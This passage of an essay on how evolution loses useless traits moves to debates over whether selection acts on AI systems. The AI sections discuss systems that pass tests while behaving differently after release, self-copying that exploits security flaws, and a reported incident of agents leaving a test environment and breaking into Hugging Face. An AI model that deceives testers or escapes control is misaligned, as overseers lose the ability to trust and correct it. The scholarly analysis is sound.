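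Biologists also disagree about how much of this DNA is useless. In 2012 the ENCODE project, which catalogued biochemical activity across the human genome, assigned a function to 80% of it. Dan Graur and other critics objected that the project had counted almost any activity as a function, even though proteins, for example, can attach to useless DNA. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues compared mammalian genomes and estimated that selection maintains about 8% of human DNA. Roscito and colleagues found that conserved non-coding stretches cover 3.3% of the mouse genome.

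Such comparisons miss DNA that became useful only recently, and DNA whose length matters but whose sequence doesn't. So they probably underestimate the useful share, but not by enough to bring it near 80%. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human, and it is hard to see why it would need so much.

### Costly signals

A peacock's train doesn't help him feed or escape from predators, but it can help him attract mates. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays are reliable because they handicap the animals that have them. Suppose the mates a long train attracts give a male two extra offspring, but the burden of growing it leaves a healthy male with one fewer and a sickly male with three fewer. Only the healthy male has more offspring overall by growing a long train, so females that choose males with long trains will tend to get healthy mates.

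Evidence from peacocks supports parts of this explanation. In the 1990s Marion Petrie and colleagues found that males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often, and that males mated less after some of their eyespots were removed. The offspring of males with larger eyespots also grew and survived better. But a seven-year study of peafowl in Japan, published in 2008, found no sign that females preferred more elaborate trains.

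How much the train burdens a peacock is also uncertain. In 2014 Graham Askew reported that removing it made no significant difference to how well peacocks took off. Growing a new train each year may be a greater burden than flying with it. In theory, a signal can be honest while doing the animal little harm, as long as faking it would do much more.

Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive among uploads and other advanced minds as signals of hidden qualities. People dance, joke and write poetry, and modern conditions alone can't explain such behaviour, because our Pleistocene ancestors also did many things with no obvious practical use. It may have helped people show qualities that others could not easily observe, such as intelligence, wealth or powerful allies. If it still did so among advanced minds, play and even consciousness might remain an advantage.

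Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature are for attracting mates, and advanced minds may reproduce without sex, as uploads would by copying themselves. Advanced minds may also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits and watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Finally, many costly signals have no value in themselves. His example is the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth.

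The lack of sexual reproduction is the weakest of these reasons, because people also use displays to attract allies and gain status, and uploads might still need both. Easier verification is a more serious problem. If an auditor can confirm that an upload is intelligent, the upload wastes resources by writing poetry to prove it. The potlatch raises a different concern, that costly display might survive in forms that nobody has reason to value.

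### How to test whether a trait is useless

The most direct way to test whether a trait has a use is to remove it, as researchers did with the mole-rat's eyes and the enhancer HLEB. A harmful effect shows that the trait has a use, but finding no effect doesn't show that it is useless. *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene* (2018) points out that deleting an enhancer may change only the length of a bone, affect only a small part of the body or cause problems only in particular environments.

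Experiments can also be too small to detect effects that matter in evolution. Suppose the standard deviation in number of offspring is half the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference, researchers would need about 40,000 animals with the trait and 40,000 without it. In a vertebrate population with an effective population size of 10,000, selection can act on differences 200 times smaller.

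If many lineages have kept a trait for millions of years despite a cost far above the drift limit, the trait probably has some benefit or is hard to lose without other damage. If the cost is below the limit, the trait's survival is little evidence of whether it is useful. Nobody has measured the cost of a whale's hip bones, so their survival in 90 species is weaker evidence that they are useful than their link with mating is.

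DNA can reveal effects too small to measure in an experiment, because useful sequences change more slowly than useless ones. Slow change shows that a sequence has been useful, but not what it was useful for. A sequence that became useless recently may also still look well preserved, as most of the blind cavefish's vision genes do.

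## How fast traits are lost and whether they return

*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed field studies and found that some traits had shrunk within a decade of becoming useless, while others had lasted for tens of thousands of years. Most studies that looked for selection against a useless trait had found it. The review rejected biologists' earlier assumption that useless traits generally disappear slowly, as neutral mutations accumulate. Fish, for example, can evolve blindness long before their vision genes decay.

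### What relaxed selection predicts

Relaxed selection removes one reason for keeping a trait, but there may be others. Lahti and colleagues therefore argue that to predict a trait's fate, biologists need to know what the trait still does for the organism, what burden it imposes and which mutations arise, as well as which source of selection has gone.

The review predicts that costly traits will shrink quickly and that traits with almost no cost will decay slowly. Some costs, such as the energy a trait uses, arise everywhere. Others arise only in certain environments, such as the slower growth of armoured sticklebacks in fresh water. A cost can also fall over time. In one New England population of potato beetles, one of the costs of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had changed. Once resistance has little cost, it may persist after farmers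 stop spraying.

Species that no longer reproduce sexually allow a comparison of costly and nearly cost-free traits in the same animals. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reports that female sexual traits seem to have shrunk more than male ones in arthropods that reproduce without mating. The theory predicts this difference because females still develop their sexual traits and bear the cost. Males are rare or absent, so their traits are hardly ever expressed and selection has little to act on.

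The prediction is less clear for traits built by many genes. Mutation has more ways to break them, but if each gene only makes the trait slightly larger or smaller, losing one saves little, so selection for the loss is weak. Lahti and colleagues report that both cavefish eyes and stickleback armour depend on a few genes with large effects and many with small ones. Some losses are much simpler. Wild fruit flies lost a wing spot when two to seven DNA letters that control a single gene changed.

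Traits with several uses should last longest. Bushcrickets that reproduce without mating no longer need to hear a mate's song but have kept some of their hearing, perhaps because it helps them avoid bats. The same applies to genes. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vitamin C, which humans and some other primates can't make. A mutation disabled the gene for the last step, but the genes for the earlier steps still work because the body needs them for other processes.

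Evidence from ground squirrels suggests that behaviour can outlast physical defences. Near Lake Tahoe, California ground squirrels have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about 3 million years, have lost both the resistance and the recognition. Lahti and colleagues suggest that the behaviour lasted longer because it shares nerves and hormones with other useful behaviours, and because it is little burden to a squirrel that never meets a snake. At the time, nobody had directly shown that such sharing preserves a trait in a wild population.

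Lahti and colleagues could not test their predictions about how fast traits are lost with field data, because too few studies had measured a trait's cost or established when selection had relaxed.

### How quickly the traits disappeared

The table collects cases from the earlier sections. The cavefish date is the range Policarpo and colleagues give for the age of the cave populations.

| Trait | Time | Source of variation | Likely cause | How complete the loss was |
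|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral genes in Spiegelman's RNA | about 270 doublings | copying errors | selection for fast copying | about 87% of the RNA |
| Ribose use in *E. coli* | 2,000 generations (ten months) | frequent new deletions | selection and mutation | 97% to 100% of cells |
| Amino acid production in *E. coli* | 2,000 generations | new mutations | selection, at least in part | a small minority of cells |
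| Spore formation in well-fed *Bacillus* | up to 6,000 generations | new mutations | mostly neutral decay | complete in the strain examined most closely |
| Genes of the rice weevil's symbiont | 28,000 years | new mutations | decay and drift, perhaps some selection | 55% of genes |
| Armour in Loberg Lake sticklebacks | 11 years (five or six generations) | an old variant from the sea | selection | three-quarters of fish low-plated, with some plates left |
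| Eyes of Mexican cavefish | at most 20,000 to 200,000 years | new mutations, perhaps also old variants | selection and decay | adult eyes gone, most vision genes intact |
| Flight in the Aldabra rail | at most 80,000 to 130,000 years | unknown | probably selection | flight gone, wings still present |
| Hips of whales | about 7 million years | unknown | probably selection for swimming | small bones left in 90 of 92 species |

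The sticklebacks changed in the fewest generations because they already had the low-plate variant. The *E. coli* populations needed new mutations to lose ribose use, but these arose about 50 times as often as the one-in-a-million rate typical of a single gene. Immigration can also speed up a loss. Lahti and colleagues describe worms that had evolved resistance to cadmium at a polluted site. After a clean-up, resistance fell sharply within 9 to 18 generations, probably in part because non-resistant worms moved in.

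Some of the variation in how long traits take to disappear comes from measuring time in years rather than generations. Two thousand generations take ten months for the bacteria in Lenski's flasks but about 1,000 years for a fish with two generations a year. Most of the figures for wild animals are also upper limits on how long the loss took, because they give the time since a population became isolated.

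Few rates of neutral decay have been measured in the wild. Trembling aspens can spread for centuries by sending up new stems from their roots, without using pollen. Lahti and colleagues cite a comparison of aspen clones of different ages, where counts of viable pollen implied that sexual fitness falls by 0.01% to 0.1% a year. If the rate stayed steady, sexual fitness would take between 700 and 7,000 years to halve.

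The cases in the table probably make loss look faster and more certain than it usually is. A missing eye attracts more attention than a useless organ that has stayed the same, and researchers can watch a whole loss only if it happens within a few decades. Lahti and colleagues' table of field studies includes only traits that shrank or disappeared. Two long experiments found less loss. Flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations still have eyes, and most of Lenski's bacteria can still grow on most of the foods missing from their flasks. To estimate a typical rate, biologists would have to list the traits that a change in conditions made useless and follow all of them, including those that persisted.

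### Broken eye genes as a clock

Counting broken vision genes, which supports a young age for the Mexican cavefish, can also help to date older cave species. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes and the Age of Eastern North American Subterranean Ecosystems* (Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the amblyopsids, a family of North American fish that live in swamps, springs and caves. The researchers searched 37 genomes from the family and its relatives for 88 genes involved in detecting light. In surface species, mutations had disabled at most 3% of the genes they found. In blind cave species, the share ranged from 10% to 48%.

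The researchers assumed a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million per DNA letter per generation and estimated that disabling mutations arise about a tenth as often. A gene with 1,000 letters would therefore break at a rate of about one in a million per generation, and the chance that it still works after t generations would be

e^(−t/1,000,000).

If 48% of the genes have broken, 52% still work, which gives t of about 650,000 generations if every gene has 1,000 letters. Brownstein and colleagues used the actual gene lengths and estimated about 750,000 generations for the Ozark cavefish, the species with the most broken genes. Their estimates for the other cave lineages range from 114,000 to 578,000 generations.

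Converting generations to years adds a large uncertainty, because an amblyopsid generation may last from 3 to 15 years. The Ozark cavefish could have lived underground for between 2.25 million and 11.3 million years. If the mutation rate were half as high, both figures would double.

The method also assumes that selection stopped maintaining all of these genes when the fish entered the caves, and that it never favoured breaking them. The fish are older than estimated if some genes were still useful, and younger if selection helped to break some. Brownstein and colleagues argue that selection can hardly have favoured breaking more vision genes once the eye had already degenerated. But some of the genes are also active outside the eye, and one of these had probably broken in the family's common ancestor, before any of its members entered caves.

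An earlier analysis, *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, concluded that the blind cavefish whose genomes were then available had all lost their eyes during the Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago. It questioned an estimate of around 10 million years for some amblyopsids because the estimate was based on very few mutations. Brownstein and colleagues counted far more mutations, but if a generation lasts only three years, even the Ozark cavefish could have gone underground during the Pleistocene.

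The cave lineages appear to have lost their sight separately, because they have lost different genes or have different mutations in the same gene. Brownstein and colleagues infer that at least four lineages colonised caves independently. About half of the Ozark cavefish's light-related genes still have no disabling mutation, although the fish has been blind for far longer than the Mexican cavefish.

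### Dollo's law and the life of an unused gene

In 1893 the palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that evolution does not reverse. Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution*, quote his claim that an organism "never returns exactly to a former state", even in the conditions its ancestors lived in. Forni and colleagues quote a version that rules out even a partial return. Biologists now usually treat any reappearance of a complex structure as a violation of Dollo's law, but under the wording Jackman and colleagues quote, a regained wing would break the law only if it matched the old one exactly.

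The usual genetic explanation for Dollo's law is that unused genes decay until they can no longer be restored. Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes*, used data on how quickly genes lose their coding information to estimate how long this takes. They considered genes for proteins that differ in how many changes they can undergo and still work. They concluded that a silenced gene has a significant chance of working again if it is reactivated within 0.5 to 6 million years. After more than 10 million years, reactivation is no longer realistic unless the gene has had another use.

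A simplified calculation with the cavefish rate, assuming one generation a year, gives similar limits. The table's second column counts only mutations that disable a gene outright. The third adds damaging changes to the protein and assumes they are equally common, which doubles the rate. The last column shows why a trait that depends on ten otherwise unused genes is much harder to recover.

| Years without use | One gene still works | One gene, at double the rate | All of ten genes still work |
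|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 6 million | 0.2% | 0.0006% | practically 0% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Other estimates are longer. Jackman and colleagues cite one, based on how quickly animals lose spare copies of genes, that puts the limit at about 8 million years and certainly no more than 16 to 24 million. Shorter stretches of DNA last longer because mutations are less likely to hit them. According to Forni and colleagues, simulations suggest that control sequences of fewer than 100 letters can remain recoverable for tens of millions of years.

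Even a whole gene can return. Dolgin, in *A gene's second coming*, reports that a human gene now linked to Crohn's disease became active again after about 25 million years. Evan Eichler, who led the study, thought this was probably the first known case. The enamel gene in mammals is more typical. *Molecular Tooth Decay* describes a survey in which this gene had decayed in several lineages of placental mammals and recovered in none.

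### Claimed returns

Evidence that whole structures can return comes mostly from evolutionary trees. Biologists record which living species have a trait and use the tree to infer which ancestors had it. In 2003 Michael Whiting, Sven Bradler and Taylor Maxwell did this for stick insects, many of which have no wings. They concluded that the group's common ancestor was wingless and that some of its descendants regained wings. The alternative is that the ancestor had wings and many lineages lost them separately.

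The choice between these histories depends on how much harder it is to regain wings than to lose them. Suppose one history needs two regains and the other needs six losses. The first is simpler if both kinds of change are equally likely, but the second is simpler if a regain counts as much as five losses. The tree alone may not be enough to set this ratio.

In 2008 Emma Goldberg and Boris Igić showed that common statistical tests can wrongly indicate that a lost trait has returned. If a trait can't return and some living species have it, the oldest ancestor in the tree must have had it too. Yet many tests are set up on the assumption that this ancestor may well have lacked the trait, which biases them against irreversible loss. Tests can also go wrong if a trait affects how often lineages split or die out. For example, if lineages without wings split more often, the winged species can end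 up as isolated branches among many wingless ones and look as if they had regained their wings.

Forni and colleagues accept these criticisms but say that recent analyses still support the view that stick insects regained their wings. Their lead author published some of that evidence himself. They also propose how the wings could have returned. Insects use many of the same genes to build wings and the plates of the body wall, so wingless stick insects would have kept those genes working. This makes a return more plausible, but it does not show that the ancestor was wingless.

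The evidence from frogs is easier to interpret. *Gastrotheca guentheri*, a South American tree frog, is the only known frog with true teeth in its lower jaw. In 2011 John Wiens analysed an evolutionary tree of 170 amphibian species and concluded that frogs lost their lower teeth at least 230 million years ago and that this species regained them within the last 5 to 17 million years. If its ancestors had kept their lower teeth throughout, all the other frog lineages that branched off along the way would have had to lose theirs independently. Wiens acknowledged that his dates depend on the accuracy of the tree and on where along a branch each change occurred.

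A gap of more than 200 million years is far longer than an unused gene could survive. But most frogs still have teeth in the upper jaw, so selection has maintained the genes for making teeth, and *G. guentheri* probably only had to reactivate them in the lower jaw. Many other claims of regained traits are harder to compare with the estimates of gene decay. *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* lists lizards that regained digits and mites that regained sex, among others, and notes that the original studies did not date the losses and returns.

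At least one trait that seemed to return may never have been completely lost. Most parasitic wasps seemed unable to make fat, so biologists inferred that their ancestor had lost the ability more than 200 million years ago and that some species had regained it. Forni and colleagues describe later work on the wasp *Leptopilina heterotoma*, which makes fat when it develops in a lean host but not in a fatty one. Biologists who tested it only in fatty hosts would have recorded the ability as lost. Most of the other species have not yet been formally tested.

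### Experiments on reversal

In 2008 Richard Borowsky crossed blind Mexican cavefish from different caves, and some of the offspring could see. Suppose fish from one cave have two broken copies of gene A, and fish from another have two broken copies of gene B. Their offspring inherit a working copy of each gene from the parent that still has it, which may be enough to build an eye without any broken gene being repaired. For sight to return this way in nature, fish would have to move between caves, and their descendants would keep their sight only if selection favoured it.

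Bacteria can restore a lost function by using a different gene. In 2015 Tiffany Taylor and colleagues deleted the gene *fleQ*, which switches on the genes for the flagellum, from *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Without flagella the bacteria could not swim, and they soon used up the food around them. Within four days, they were swimming again. The first mutation made a related protein, which normally controls nitrogen uptake, so active that it also switched on the flagellum genes. The change disrupted the cell's use of nitrogen. A second mutation made the protein act more on the flagellum genes and less on its old targets. The bacteria recovered so quickly because all the genes for building a flagellum were still intact.

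A protein that has kept evolving can be much harder to reverse. In 2009 Jamie Bridgham, Eric Ortlund and Joseph Thornton studied a hormone receptor whose distant ancestor had responded to a wider range of hormones. They reconstructed ancient versions of the protein and reversed the main mutations that had narrowed its response. The old function did not return, because other mutations had since made the protein unstable in its earlier shape. The encyclopedia article *Dollo's law* explains that several of these would first have to reverse by chance, without help from selection. The genes for this receptor never fell out of use, so decay can't explain why the change was hard to reverse.

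A few mutations may be enough to stop a gene from evolving back to an earlier version. Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT studied versions of an antibiotic resistance gene with different combinations of mutations, and found that reversal became less likely the more mutations separated two versions. With four mutations, Gore told Research & Development World, the system is "unable to get back to where it started". This result comes from one gene under particular conditions, and other genes may behave differently.

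### What keeps return possible

Jackman and colleagues propose that a lost structure can return only if the animal still has a similar one elsewhere. Their experiments on zebrafish support this. The ancestors of zebrafish lost the teeth in their mouths at least 50 million years ago but kept those in their throats. When the researchers stopped embryos from breaking down retinoic acid, a substance that guides development, partly hardened teeth began to form in the mouth.

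Living birds have no teeth. Some chicken embryos with a lethal mutation begin to form them, but the teeth have no enamel, and the genes for making enamel have decayed in birds. The early steps of tooth formation probably survived because birds use some of the same genes to make feathers and scales. So when a lost structure shares genes with one still in use, part of its development can survive, even if too little survives to rebuild the whole structure.

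A trait returns more easily when the old variant still exists in the population or nearby, as it did for the sticklebacks that regained their plates in Lake Washington. It also returns more easily when it has changed only in size, as the brain did relative to the body in farmed and feral mink. In both cases, the animals still had a working version of the trait to build on.

Microbes can even regain genes that their lineage had lost completely. Forni and colleagues describe yeasts that lost a cluster of genes for using the sugar galactose and regained it from other species tens of millions of years later. A strain of the photosynthetic bacterium *Acaryochloris marina* regained the genes for a light-harvesting pigment in the same way. Symbionts sealed inside insect cells rarely have the chance to acquire genes from other species.

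## Whether AI systems evolve by selection as organisms do

AI developers can restore a lost feature far more easily than microbes can regain a lost gene, because they can borrow a method from a rival or go back to an old version of their own product. AI development differs from natural evolution in other ways too, and since 2023 biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over how much natural selection acts on AI systems. If it hardly acts on them, blind fish and shrunken genomes are a poor guide to what these systems might lose.

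### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, none of which requires DNA. Individuals must vary, offspring must inherit some of the variation, and some variants must spread faster than others.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because companies and armed forces will adapt them to different purposes. Developers build new systems from old ones, or at least reuse designs and training data, so later systems will resemble earlier ones. That resemblance is enough for inheritance, even without reproduction. And people will copy or imitate the more effective agents more often.

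Hendrycks bases this general version of Darwinism on the Price equation, which gives the change in a population's average value of any trait, z, from one round of copying to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much an individual's copies differ from it in the trait. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average over all individuals.

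One of Hendrycks's own examples shows how the two terms work. Some companies might tell their agents never to break the law, and others might tell them only not to get caught. The looser agents have more options, so they will tend to do better. Suppose that each rule starts with half of the agents, and that users make 1.1 copies of a looser agent for every copy of a strict one. The looser agents' share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one round, which is the effect of the first term. But if developers also retrain 5% of the new looser copies to follow the strict rule, the second term outweighs the first and the share falls to 49.8%. (The numbers are invented.)

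Hendrycks expects competition to weaken safety measures and leave selection as a dominant force. He thinks selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A developer who builds an altruistic system doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because other developers' less altruistic systems will outcompete it. AI generations could also be very short, so AI systems might evolve as much in one year as a species does in thousands. Like Bostrom, he allows that worldwide coordination could stop the competition.

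### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think this tells us little. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which evolving populations are placed by how closely they resemble a textbook case of natural selection in various respects. These include how accurately individuals are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but have no source of variation.

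The table compares a textbook case with AI development as Boudry and Friederich describe it.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | random and mostly small changes | deliberate changes, sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | from one or two parents | from many lineages, including competitors |
| Selection | by the environment, without foresight | by people who have purposes in mind |

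Biological evidence only weakly supports the argument that selection becomes less effective when lineages borrow heavily from one another. In the SAR11 ocean bacteria, frequent exchange of DNA probably makes selection more effective.

Boudry and Friederich's case depends more on foresight. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as much as for wolves. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then predicts the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. As long as people decide which systems to release, copy and discard, they can select for docility.

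Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also consider that a selfish system might work out what its selectors want and pretend to be docile. They reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, since such a system must already be selfish. But selection can favor deceptive traits without any intention to deceive. If a test can't distinguish docile systems from those that merely behave well during testing, breeders will keep both kinds, and the second kind will spread if it does better after release.

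### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises without people directing it, as it did among the parasitic programs in Tierra.

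Their examples of breeding include genetic algorithms, a 1960s technique in which a computer repeatedly varies candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the best. Developers now use similar cycles to improve whole models and the instructions they give them. Müller and colleagues think some recent systems are moving towards an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a program from its archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Because these programs are themselves coding agents, the system also gets better at making improvements.

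Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees about this example. A program's chance of having offspring in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends mainly on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose, and none of the programs reproduces outside the experiment. This is still breeding by the definition Müller and colleagues use.

They have two stronger objections to the comparison with domestic animals. The first is that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The second is that selection happens at several stages. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select for keeping people's attention, and a criminal may select for skill at breaking into computers.

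Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced dog breeds and crop varieties, and he argues that different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same selfish direction. He accepts that criminals may breed harmful systems, but attributes the harm to their aims rather than to blind evolution. His reply answers the claim that selection would be blind, but it doesn't show that most people would want the outcome, since no single breeder chooses the resulting mixture of systems.

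The other objection is that developers select AI systems for ability, which could make them harder to control, since people control other species largely by being cleverer. Farmers selected for fur colour, milk or the size of an ear of corn, none of which makes an animal or plant harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

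Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes software and operates computers has abilities that could help it evade control. But he is right that ability alone doesn't give a system a motive to escape.

### The exchange in PNAS

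Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge the systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws in other computers.

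They add that this copying did not result from evolution, though it could make an ecosystem possible. That is a fair reading, because copying satisfies only part of Lewontin's conditions. Selection would also require copies that differ in ways their own copies inherit. A reader commenting on Boudry's next essay raises a similar case, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The attack shows that agents can act outside their developers' control, but not that a population of them was evolving.

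In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries rejected nuclear power. He accepts that developers judge AI systems by their behaviour, but replies that every dog breeder before modern genetics judged dogs the same way. This shows that breeding can work without understanding the animal's biology, but it doesn't address rare failures, which matter much more in a system with millions of copies than in a dog.

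Both sides consider unsupervised replication dangerous. Boudry and Friederich had written that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, would be a grave danger. Boudry now thinks that someone will probably release such systems eventually, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban on doing so. He doubts that this would end humanity, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. The biological precedent is strongest for species that have evolved together, which the Guam rail and the brown tree snake had not.

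So the remaining disagreement is about how close an ecosystem is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

### What each scenario would remove

These writers all discuss traits that AI systems might gain, such as selfishness or skill at evading control. Boudry argues that a drive for dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Losing a trait is easier, because a useless function can disappear in a single step. One deletion removed ribose use from *E. coli*, and a developer can drop a feature from the next version because it slows the product. Boudry's reasons for doubting that AI systems will become selfish therefore give little assurance that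 they will keep traits that people value.

Under breeding, a costly trait can last if the selectors value it and can tell which systems have it. Suppose that a trait reduces the number of copies a system leaves by a share c, because it uses extra computing power. Selectors make a share v more copies of any system that passes their test for the trait. If a share d of the systems with the trait pass, and a share f of imitators without it also pass, the trait's net advantage is about

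v × (d − f) − c.

The table uses invented values of 2% for c and, where selectors value the trait, 10% for v. An ecosystem has no such selectors, so the trait has to offset c by making the system more successful.

| Scenario | Pass with the trait (d) | Pass without it (f) | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeders who don't value the trait | no test | no test | −2% |
| Breeders with a good test | 95% | 5% | +7% |
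| Breeders with a poor test | 95% | 85% | −1% |
| Ecosystem, trait has no use | no test | no test | −2% |
| Ecosystem, trait improves success by 3% | no test | no test | +1% |

With the poor test, the trait declines even though every breeder wants to keep it. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on the underlying problem: "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Breeders can select for politeness and playfulness because these are visible in what a system does, but consciousness is not. Boudry notes that a language model can profess its undying love without feeling it, because it has learned from human writing. A breeder who wanted to keep conscious systems and judged them by what they wrote would have an f close to d.

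Stronger selection doesn't help if the test is poor. *The sterile society*, which is about human institutions, argues that intense competition on a measurable proxy for success removes valuable things the proxy doesn't record. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares models of AI evolution and concludes that when the selection criteria are mistaken, systems that can direct their own improvement may reach the rewarded behaviour sooner without correcting the mistake.

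The breeders may themselves be under selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes, as one limit of its model, that real selection on AI may act through the organisations that build and deploy it. A company that accepts a 2% higher cost to keep a trait will lose business to one that doesn't, unless its customers, investors or regulators also value the trait. Under severe competition, breeding could then remove the same traits as an ecosystem would. If there are many breeders with different tastes, and some can afford to follow them, a costly trait might survive in a few lineages, as unusual dog breeds do. Bostrom would still count this as a loss if those lineages held a shrinking share of all resources.

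In an ecosystem, no one favours a trait for its own sake. The trait lasts if it helps the systems that have it survive and spread, or if removing it would damage something else that helps them do so. Enforcing the trait from outside would meet the problem that Müller and colleagues describe with antibiotics. If inspectors deleted systems that lacked the trait but missed some, they would select for systems that could pass inspection without it.

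### Whether a goal has a computing cost

Bostrom's scenarios concern activities that visibly use resources, such as play. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that merely having a goal can be a disadvantage if the goal has nothing to do with intelligence. It responds to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

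According to the post, such a machine is possible, and great intelligence need not bring human morality with it, but in a long competition the machine would eventually lose to a rival that valued intelligence itself. As the paperclip machine's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It would also have to reject changes to itself that made it more capable but weakened its devotion to paperclips. The rival would avoid this "compute penalty". If so, selection would threaten human values as much as the goal of making paperclips, since love and art would also have to be reinterpreted as a machine's understanding changed.

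A paperclip maker can, however, pursue knowledge and computing power for as long as they are useful and leave the paperclips until later. The author accepts this but doubts that its goal would survive repeated self-modification as well as a direct preference for intelligence would. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, an analysis of how training shapes an AI's motivations, gives a reason to doubt that the direct preference has this advantage. Selection acts on behaviour, so very different motivations can be equally fit if they lead to the same behaviour. A goal is at a disadvantage only to the extent that it changes what the agent does or how much computing it uses.

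The size of the penalty therefore matters, and the post gives no estimate. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and an agent that reinvests all its income doubles its resources each period. If one agent reinvests everything and the other spends 5% of its income on play, the second will hold only about 7% of their combined resources after 100 periods. If the second instead spends one millionth of its income on remembering and interpreting its goal, the two will still be almost equal. In a small population, drift would outweigh a penalty that small, much as it lets unused DNA persist in vertebrates.

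This makes the argument much weaker for goals that an agent can postpone than for activities it carries out now. An agent that valued play but put it off until the competition was over could keep up with its rivals. But it would not play in the meantime, and it would never play if the competition never ended, so selection could preserve the goal while removing the activity that made it worth having.

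It is also unclear whether the winner would value intelligence. The author calls intelligence "fitness across niches", but organisms often do well with less of it. One commenter cites ants, and suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly and stole useful mechanisms from one another might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author answers that ants aren't competing with people for control, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This may be true of control, but selection favors whatever gains more copies and resources. Tapeworms and *Sacculina* have done well with much-reduced bodies, and fast-flying bats seem to have done well with smaller brains than their ancestors had.

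The author lists results that would count against the argument, such as narrow-minded agents regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments, but reports no experiments. The author considers the hardest case to be an agent with a trivial goal that wins once, eliminates its rivals and so ends the selection. The author replies that such an agent would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. But the agent could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, and with no rivals it could survive the disadvantage of having a trivial goal.

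## What happens to costly and unused features in AI systems

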